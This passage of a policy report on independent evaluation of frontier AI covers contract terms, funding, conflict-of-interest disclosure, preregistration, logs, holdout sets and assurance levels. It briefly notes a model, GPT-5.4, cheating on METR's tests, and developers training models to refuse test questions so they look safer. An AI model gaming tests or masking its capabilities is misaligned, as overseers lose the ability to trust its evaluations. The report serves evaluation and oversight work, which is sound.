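The right to publish protects an evaluation much less if the developer can remove the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for listed reasons, such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. But a developer can interpret those reasons broadly. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on the grounds that it could help rivals move faster, which would probably qualify as an intellectual property reason.

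A third party should settle disputes over what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration, or a standard-setting body once one exists. The contract should name the arbitrator before testing starts, because arguing about who decides would cause the delay that the term is meant to prevent. The evaluator would publish on time, leaving out only the disputed passages until the arbitrator rules. A developer could still overload the arbitrator with requests, though making it pay for the ones it loses would discourage this. Little evidence supports this term, and it may be hard to find an arbitrator who understands AI and has no ties to the industry.

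### Methods, access and test questions

The evaluator should choose the tasks, the elicitation methods and what counts as success, so that the developer can't insist on an easier test. Brundage and colleagues would also let the evaluator widen the scope after finding something unexpected. The best evidence for giving the evaluator this control is fairly weak. It comes from clinical trials, where those at high risk of funder influence exaggerate treatment effects.

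A developer could get around this term by giving advice that is hard to ignore. For example, OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. The request is sensible because many users will use the model that way, but an evaluator with only a week might not get past the baseline. The contract should let the evaluator reject advice, and the evaluator should register its test plan before it sees any results.

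Freedom to choose methods is little use without enough time and computing power. UK AISI's simulated network attacks provide direct evidence for a minimum computing budget. OpenAI reports that raising the budget in these tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so any fixed number of tokens could soon be too low. A better rule is to keep raising the budget until scores level off or the evaluator has spent as much as a plausible attacker would. If time or money runs out first, the report should call the result a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends.

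The contract should also set a minimum number of working weeks and list the model versions the evaluator will get, including one without safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) warns that a developer may be tempted to give evaluators one version and customers another. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary ID to identify it without revealing anything about its design. However, an evaluator that uses the model through the developer's servers may be unable to confirm that the ID is genuine.

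If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that never received a version of the model without safeguards would then report that it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, not that it found none.

The developer should also promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions or the model's answers without the evaluator's consent. OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath. The risk is serious because most tests run on the developer's own servers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on its fully private questions.

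In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer might want to train on the test to lower the score, although people usually worry about training that raises it. The developer could train the model to refuse those particular questions, which would make it look safer than it is. A developer could also comply with a ban on training on the test questions but train on close copies of them, which a holdout set could help to expose. Special hardware could eventually keep the questions hidden from the developer during the test. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

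### Payment, dismissal and authorship

A developer that funds an evaluation should pay a fixed fee before any results exist, so that it can't withhold the money if the results are bad. This is easy to write into a contract but probably reduces bias only a little, since agents on a fixed fee still favoured their clients in a negotiation experiment by Moore and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also think a fixed fee is not enough by itself.

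A developer could also reward an evaluator through other business, such as a consulting contract. A cap on income from any one client would limit this. Rules in other fields often become stricter when a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator paid only by developers would need at least seven clients under a 15 percent cap and at least ten under a 10 percent cap. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

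The contract should let the developer end an evaluation only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and let the evaluator keep and publish whatever it has found. Future access is harder to protect. A promise not to retaliate is difficult to enforce because a developer can always claim that its priorities have changed. The contract should instead cover several models, perhaps the next three, so that the evaluator never has to prove retaliation. The pressure on the evaluator would return as the contract neared its end, but the two sides could reduce it by agreeing on renewal before the last evaluation begins.

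The evidence that this pressure matters is indirect. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with developers affected its Frontier Risk Report. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. It also reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Most of these researchers lack contracts like METR's, but an evaluator could reasonably conclude that developers sometimes punish people who report problems.

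No employee of the developer should be an author of the report. An employee who was an author could delay the report by withholding approval, as company employees could in some drug trials. The evidence that this matters is slight, but the rule has little downside, because the developer's engineers could still explain how the model works and the company could publish a signed reply.

The rule would not cover people who have recently left the developer. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's conflict checklist did not include his recent job. There is no sign that this affected the findings, and a long ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know most about these models. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical work but don't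 lead the evaluation.

### A biological finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Monday, June 15. On June 1, an evaluator finds that the model, with its safeguards removed, can guide a biology student through an expert-level step in making a dangerous virus. The table compares an approval right like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts with the terms proposed here.

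| Date | Approval right | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Evaluator tells the developer, and the finding is confidential | Evaluator tells the developer and a public body named in the contract |
| June 3 | Evaluator submits its report, with no deadline for an answer | Evaluator submits its report, and five working days of review begin |
| June 10 | Developer disputes the elicitation and asks for more tests | Review ends; developer has corrected an error and asked to remove the laboratory details and the score |
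| June 11 | No decision | Evaluator publishes its conclusion without the laboratory details, and holds back the score |
| June 12 | No decision | Arbitrator rules that the evaluator can publish the score |
| June 15 | Developer launches, and its system card mentions outside testing | Developer decides whether to launch, and the public knows about the finding |

The developer's June 10 objection under the approval right might be fair. Real attackers would face safeguards, and the evaluator may have overestimated how much help the student got. But the developer can launch without settling the question. If it also adds last-minute safety training, the results on the earlier snapshot could stay confidential even though customers are using nearly the same model.

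The evaluator couldn't safely warn the government either. Only OpenAI's excerpt for researchers allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. None of the excerpts contains an exception for voluntary warnings, though the full agreements might. The proposed terms therefore name a public body, such as UK AISI, that the evaluator can warn immediately.

This scenario is pessimistic. Most developers wouldn't want to help someone make a virus, and a private warning might well persuade them to delay. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 when it could probably have withheld it. But under an approval right, the public has to rely on the developer to disclose such warnings.

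Publishing on June 11 might lead thieves to try harder to steal the model, but ordinary attackers couldn't use it yet. If customers already had the model, it would be reasonable to withhold the finding for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the developer repaired its safeguards.

Under the proposed terms, the developer could still launch on June 15 as planned and publish a reply arguing that its safeguards are adequate. But customers, journalists and regulators would know what the evaluator had found.

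### Who else could pay?

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million.

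Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit lasting several months and based mainly on direct evidence would cost $1 million or more. Even the smallest contribution could pay for up to about ten such audits. Brundage and colleagues also estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI, so the fund might run out of qualified people before it ran out of money.

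A pooled fund would stop an evaluator from losing its income because it displeased one developer. The evaluator could still lose its income if it displeased all of them, for example by publishing a finding that slowed down the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also ease worries about competition law when rivals pool their money. But if the fund is voluntary, a developer can leave after a harsh report.

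A compulsory levy would solve that problem, because a developer couldn't stop paying. A government would have to set the rate, collect the money and exempt companies too small to afford it. It would also gain some influence over the evaluators, which is a drawback if it has a political stake in the results.

Insurers could pay for evaluations instead of developers, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think this makes them natural clients for auditors. However, an insurer would have too little reason to pay for tests of the worst risks, because it loses only what its policies cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that catastrophic risks are hard to insure, and argue that developers would need to be clearly legally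 liable for the harm they cause.

Philanthropy already works to some extent, and METR does important work while refusing developers' money. But Koivula and Tlaie call donations unpredictable and insufficient for a larger field. Donors also have their own views and interests. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties may bias an evaluator towards alarm, while a donor's shares in an AI company could bias it the other way. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

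Developers could still choose their evaluators under any of these payment arrangements. The same paper recommends that lawmakers require companies to fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. The successful reform in Gujarat included assignment by a neutral body, but the experiment couldn't isolate how much that helped. In AI, a neutral body might assign someone with the wrong expertise, and an evaluator that moved between rival developers could leak one company's secrets to another.

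Letting developers reject an evaluator would address some of these concerns, but each rejection gives them back some control. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, the developer got a reassuring score 84 percent of the time by picking the most lenient and 31 percent of the time from a random draw. If the developer could reject the strictest evaluator before the draw, it would get a reassuring score about 38 percent of the time, and if it could reject the two strictest, about 50 percent. A single rejection therefore seems acceptable, especially if the developer has to give a reason.

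### Secrets, hazards and mistakes

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked training method could be valuable to a rival. Evaluators need some of the same information to interpret their results, and they also need to hide their test questions from developers.

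This conflict is manageable in most dangerous-capability evaluations, because a reader can learn that a model helped with a virus without learning how the developer trained it. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice of "clean teams" from company mergers, where a few people see the sensitive material and stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The problem is harder when the secrets are the evidence, as in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Even under a strict contract, the public would probably see only part of that evidence, but the arbitrator and the company's board should see all of it.

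Canada's AI safety institute, in an argument summarised by UK AISI, favours maximum transparency about what an evaluation is for and how it works. It would still withhold sensitive biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber test data, as well as details of how to get around safeguards. A contract could let the developer ask to remove details of how a model does something dangerous, but not the finding on whether it can. In rare cases that finding could itself help an attacker, and the arbitrator could allow a short delay in publishing it.

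Evaluators also make mistakes, and a false alarm two weeks before launch could cost a developer a lot of money. Giving the developer a right to comment should catch most errors. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record so that readers can see how the evaluator responded. If the evaluator refuses to correct a real mistake, the developer can publish its own evidence. This remedy is imperfect because the alarm may get more attention than the reply, but an approval right would let the developer block correct findings too.

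### Would strict terms end voluntary access?

A developer that dislikes strict terms can refuse to give an evaluator access. Companies may have avoided JAMA for a similar reason, since it published far fewer company-funded trials after it began requiring independent statistical analysis.

Suppose lax terms would lead to 100 evaluations over ten years and strict terms to 60, and one in ten finds something alarming. Under the lax terms, developers would learn of ten dangers, but if they blocked half of those reports, the public would learn of only five. Under the strict terms, both would learn of six. Strict terms are better for the public in this example, but developers would miss four private warnings that they might have acted on. If developers blocked only a fifth of alarming reports, both they and the public would learn of more dangers under the lax terms.

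Nobody knows how often developers accept such terms, but recent agreements suggest that they will accept more than they used to. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under their new arrangement. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). This arrangement is fairly close to the publication terms proposed here, though the proposed terms also include an arbitrator.

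Evaluators would have a stronger negotiating position if they all asked for the same terms, because a developer couldn't then hire a more accommodating evaluator instead. A developer could still buy private advice on looser terms, as long as it didn't present the result as an independent evaluation.

### Which terms need a law?

Developers could agree to most of these terms now, but some would last only as long as the developer wanted them to.

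| Term | Could developers agree to it? | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Publication after a fixed review | Yes, and Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's conclusions | A duty to report serious dangers to a public body |
| Listed redactions, with arbitration | Probably, though the arbitration would be new | An official who can read the full report |
| Evaluator control of methods | Yes | Little |
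| Minimum access, time and computing budget | In part | The same minimum for every developer |
| Fixed payment in advance | Yes | Little, unless it also changed who pays |
| No dismissal or loss of access over findings | Only while the contract lasts | A right to test later models |
| No developer employees as authors | Yes | Little |
| No training on the tests | Yes | Power to inspect the developer's records |

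A duty to report might be the simplest of these laws to pass. Researchers bound by the terms in OpenAI's excerpt could then report a serious danger without renegotiating their contracts, and the duty would probably also override stricter contracts. The law would have to define a serious danger quite narrowly, or evaluators would report everything to be safe and officials would struggle to find the urgent cases.

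A guaranteed right to test future models almost certainly needs a law, because a developer can decline to sign the next contract. A levy that developers can't avoid almost certainly needs one too. Developers could begin by jointly promising to let a neutral body assign evaluators, but a developer assigned a strict evaluator would be tempted to break that promise.

Lawmakers also have to decide how quickly to act. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends basing requirements on a system's risk and use, and phasing them in as the science of evaluation improves. Phasing in makes sense for detailed test standards, which could be out of date within months. There is less reason to delay rules on who picks the evaluator or whether the evaluator can publish, since those don't depend on knowing how best to test a model.

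## What should be disclosed, and how could outsiders check it?

An evaluation report should disclose who paid for the work and chose the evaluator, what the contract allowed, which versions of the model the evaluator had, and which evaluations were never published. Merely disclosing a conflict of interest does little, because readers don't know how far to adjust for it, and in some experiments disclosure made advice worse. Specific disclosures are more useful, especially if someone can check them. Evaluators could already register their plans, keep their logs and list their engagements publicly. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that the model an evaluator tested is the one the developer uses.

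### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students took part, as either estimators or advisors. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. Advisors could examine the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator a written suggestion.

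Some advisors earned the most if the estimators guessed accurately. Others earned more if the estimators guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict of interest | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
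| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisors' suggestions by $4. The gap between suggestions and guesses grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew by 30 percent. They earned less, though the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

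Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisors' behaviour. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

Students in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. This is why the average guess under disclosure looks almost perfect, although individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices, avoided this problem and found similar effects on earnings.

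Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe later experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias because advisors could build a reputation, their audience could punish them, or they worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that bad advice in these experiments was too obviously a lie. In one experiment, advisors knew the narrow range that contained the right answer, and many still suggested a number outside it.

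Cain is defending his own experiments, but the objection applies to AI evaluation. An evaluator who has to decide whether a model can "reliably" help with a cyberattack usually has several defensible answers. But an evaluator doesn't earn more for every reader it misleads, so the danger is probably smaller than the coin-jar experiments suggest. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI evaluators become more lenient after disclosing a developer's money.

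### What readers do with a funding statement

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how American doctors react to company funding. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 internists each read three summaries of imaginary drug trials. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder.

The doctors recognised good methods, but they marked down company-funded trials almost as much as poorly designed ones. MDedge reports that they were 36 percent less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, and 32 percent less likely after a company-funded trial than after one with no funding statement. These percentages describe changes in odds, so the share of doctors willing to prescribe would have fallen by less.

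The discount was similar for high-rigour and low-rigour trials. This is partly rational, though it seems unfair to a company that ran an excellent trial. The Cochrane review found an industry bias that standard quality checks don't explain, so good methods should not remove all of a reader's doubts.

Other doctors barely reacted to disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) showed 354 French general practitioners one summary each from a set of 75 real company-funded trials. Naming the company raised their average confidence by 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and naming both the company and the authors' ties to it lowered confidence by 0.4 points. Either difference could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

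In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with a company funding statement and 4.76 without one. Yet they strongly agreed, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. The American doctors may have reacted more because each saw three summaries and could compare the funding statements.

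Readers also can't tell from a warning about bias what to believe instead. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States and gave them figures 50 percent above or below the right answers. Some students also read that the figures came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the misleading figures. A reader may likewise remember a finding of "no serious cyber risk" but forget who funded the evaluation.

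A specific disclosure helps readers judge the direction of an error and how to check for it more than a statement that "the developer funded this work." For example, if an evaluator had five days and a small computing budget, the result is probably too low, and a longer test with a larger budget could show whether it is.

### What a report should disclose

Several guidelines already cover parts of what should be disclosed. *Audit Cards* (2025) calls for disclosure of how the auditors were chosen and paid, and what access, time and computing power they had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report in-kind support, including model access, and flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report chemical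 and biological tests in their own model reports.

In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks for the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating. These are good technical requirements, but they leave out who paid, who chose the evaluator and who approved the text.

A full list would cover both the test and the relationship behind it.

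| What to disclose | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Money and credits, with amounts, dates and their share of the evaluator's income | How much the evaluator would lose if the relationship ended |
| Who chose the evaluator, and whom else the developer considered | Whether the developer could have picked a lenient one |
| The exact clauses on publication, redaction and termination | Whether the developer could have blocked or stopped the work, even if it didn't |
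| Access dates, model versions, safeguards and computing budget | Whether the evaluator could have missed a danger, and whether customers use the same model |
| Who wrote and edited the text, and what the developer asked to change | Whether the developer's comments changed a conclusion |
| What the evaluator redacted, why, and whether it affects the conclusion | How much the reader has to take on trust |
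| Evaluations of the same developer that the evaluator began but did not publish | Whether the published reports are a selected sample |

Much of this is easy to provide. SecureBio already reports its funding, its access window and whether redactions matter, and it publishes corrections. METR has also said whether redactions affected its conclusions. The contract clauses are harder to disclose because OpenAI's 2025 excerpts make an agreement's terms confidential, so the contract would have to let the evaluator quote them.

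Readers can learn a lot about a company's role in a study from a few sentences of disclosure. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared several AI tools for doctors, including one from OpenEvidence. It discloses that the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the people who rated the answers. The authors had no affiliation with the company, wrote the analysis plan in advance, and did the statistics without knowing which system had produced which answer. They also released the questions, answers, ratings and code.

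Readers can tell from this that OpenEvidence had little chance to influence the statistics but some chance to influence the data. The statement "OpenEvidence had no role in the analysis" would apparently also have been true, but much less useful. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives a similar example from a trial funded by the drug company Merck. The trial's paper names the employees who took part and describes what they did.

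An AI evaluator's statement could look like this. The developer, Northfield, is invented.

> Northfield paid us a fixed fee of $400,000 before testing began and gave us $150,000 in model credits. The fee was 12 percent of our income this year. Northfield approached two other evaluators before choosing us. It chose the subject, cyberattacks, and we chose the tasks and the pass mark. We tested version 4.2-c from March 2 to March 20, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. We had a version without safety training for only the last four days. Northfield has since released version 4.2-e, which we have not tested. Our contract let Northfield comment for five working days and request redactions, but not block this report. Our staff wrote the text. Northfield asked for 14 changes and we made nine. One changed a conclusion. We had called the model "able" to complete the simulated attack, and now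 call it "sometimes able". We removed two passages about training methods, which do not affect our conclusions. We have begun five evaluations of Northfield's models and published four, including this one. Northfield withdrew our access partway through the unpublished one.

Northfield could probably have said only that it had no role in conducting or analyzing the study. Readers would then not have learned that customers use an untested version, that the evaluator had only four days with the most revealing version, or that an evaluation is missing.

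A good statement could become an excuse for a bad arrangement. Cain and Banker think the most serious harm of disclosure may be that people rely on it instead of reducing the conflict. Northfield's evaluator would still be better off with a contract that didn't let Northfield withdraw access without a reason. Readers would also still need a way to check whether the statement is true.

### Registering the plan

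Researchers register a plan by filing their questions, methods and measure of success with a third party before they have any results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had registered in advance, two (8 percent) did.

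Registration may not explain the whole fall, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which made further benefits harder to find. Company co-sponsorship made no apparent difference to the results. This suggests that researchers may pick flattering outcomes without a company's encouragement, and a non-interference clause wouldn't prevent that.

Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in psychology when they compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 "registered reports", for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, but that habit would have to be very strong to explain the entire gap. The journal's promise to publish probably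 matters as much as the registration, because it ensures that negative results are published too.

Before testing, an AI evaluator could register that a model will count as dangerous if it completes at least five of 20 attack tasks. If the model then completes six, the evaluator can't discount two of them as too easy without readers noticing. If the full plan would be hazardous to publish, the evaluator could file it with a government institute and publish only an outline.

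The plan should set a minimum for testing, because evaluators need room to follow up surprises. An evaluator who finds partway through that the model works much better with another tool should use that tool and label the result as unplanned. Registration mostly reduced positive findings in medicine and psychology. It can't fix weak elicitation, because an evaluator can register a test that is too weak to find a danger.

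### Keeping logs and taking a second look

If an evaluator keeps every prompt, setting and output, another team can check how it counted successes. The counting method can change the result a lot, as it did when METR's reviewers excluded GPT-5.4's cheating.

An inspector would also want to know that nobody had altered or deleted the logs. *IBIB* (2026), a test of business AI systems by employees of a company that sells them, uses a hash to protect its private test set. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An evaluator could publish hashes of its test questions before testing and of its logs afterwards, so that an inspector who later got access to the files could confirm they were the originals.

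A hash doesn't show that the logs were complete when the evaluator hashed them, or that the questions were good. *IBIB* admits that readers can't disprove claims about a private test set. But the developer's servers also record how much the evaluator used the model. If the developer billed for 600 runs and the evaluator's log contains 540, someone should explain the other 60.

A second team can reanalyse the same logs or run the test again. Tijdink and colleagues mention Study 329, a company-sponsored antidepressant trial in which reanalysis by a later team found serious side effects that the original paper had not reported. By contrast, JAMA's editor thought that the journal's compulsory reanalyses had rarely changed results meaningfully. The difference could arise because reanalysis should find more when researchers already have a reason to be suspicious. It would make sense to reanalyse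 a random sample of AI evaluations, as the back-checks in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and any others that look odd.

Repeating a test can reveal more, but it rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

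Those differences don't show that anyone was dishonest, because the organisations may have used different prompts or budgets. Readers often can't tell whether they did, since 96.5 percent of the results Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Evaluators could fix this fairly easily by publishing their settings, even when they have to keep the questions secret.

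### Holdout sets and a public register

A holdout set helps show whether a developer has trained its model on an evaluator's other questions. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of 200 familiar questions correctly and 45 percent of the holdout questions, which are equally hard. With 50 holdout questions, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 20. With 200 holdout questions, it would appear less than one time in 300. A small holdout set can therefore catch such training only when it raises scores by a fairly large amount.

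*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of their test questions, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training material. It describes impartial third parties, including government institutes, as well suited to keeping the withheld questions.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a lower score on the familiar questions than on the holdout set would be suspicious. Either way, a holdout set becomes less useful with use, because the developer's servers receive every question the evaluator asks.

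None of these checks would reveal an evaluation that never led to a published report. For that, outsiders need a public register of evaluations. Each entry would name the developer, the evaluator and the broad subject, and give the start date and the expected report date. The evaluator would later add a link to the report or explain why there isn't one. If the register listed 12 evaluations of a developer's models and only nine reports had appeared, journalists and regulators would know to ask about the other three.

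The best evidence for a register comes from psychiatric drug trials, where the advantage of company-funded trials narrowed after journals began to require registration. A missing report wouldn't prove suppression, since the developer may have cancelled the model or the evaluator may have run out of staff. The register could protect launch plans by hiding each entry until the model is released or six months have passed, whichever comes first. The developer and the evaluator should file separately, so that neither can leave out an engagement unnoticed. They could still agree to call the work "consulting" and file nothing, so a legal duty would be better than a voluntary scheme.

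### What the four AI Assurance Levels leave to trust

Readers also need to know how much checking supports a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing, with some internal information; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
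| 2: moderate | Months of work with internal records and staff interviews; $1 million or more | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the other areas are similar, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors |
| 3: high | Several years with full access to models and training data; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
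| 4: very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks and surprise inspections; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

A level 1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, though a better-equipped team might still find some. At level 2, the auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

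In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become achievable by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and others invested heavily. The embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic seem closest to level 2, because they involve internal access and some last for months. Outsiders can't tell whether they meet all of its requirements.

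The company may pay its auditors at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 someone else must pay them. Level 1 requires standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, and level 2 adds cooling-off periods and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. So at the levels feasible now, readers still have to judge a financial conflict largely from disclosures, which the experiments suggest they do badly.

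A higher audit level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a developer advertised a "level 2 audit" without giving the conclusion, customers could mistake the level for a safety rating.

### Changing models, hazardous results and the developer's servers

When a developer updates its model every week, a report can be out of date before anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding come with the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Northfield's evaluator could write that its finding lapses if Northfield retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens a safeguard.

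Registered plans, logs and reanalysis still work in this situation because they concern the version that the evaluator tested. Repeating the test requires the developer to keep that version. For later versions, the evaluator could run a small set of tasks automatically after every update and do a full evaluation if the scores changed. This would require few resources, but it could miss an improvement in an ability that the small set doesn't cover.

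Hazardous results mainly limit who can check an evaluation. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public can learn how an evaluator built and validated a dangerous test, perhaps through harmless invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. A vetted second team could therefore reanalyse transcripts from a biological test even if those transcripts shouldn't be published. A developer can't reasonably call payment, contract clauses, access dates or the number of unpublished evaluations hazardous, because they don't reveal how to do anything dangerous.

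The hardest problem is that the developer controls the servers, so an evaluator can't be sure it is testing the version customers use. If the model has been released, the evaluator can buy ordinary access without identifying itself and compare those answers with the ones from its test. This takes many questions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and matching answers don't prove that the two versions are identical. If the answers clearly differ, the developer would need to explain why.

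An internal model has no customer version that outsiders could compare it with. The hardware checks that could prove which model was running belong to level 4, so for now readers have to trust the developer. The developer should have to publish a signed statement naming the version it provided. If that statement were false and concerned catastrophic risk, California's attorney general might be able to seek a penalty under SB 53.
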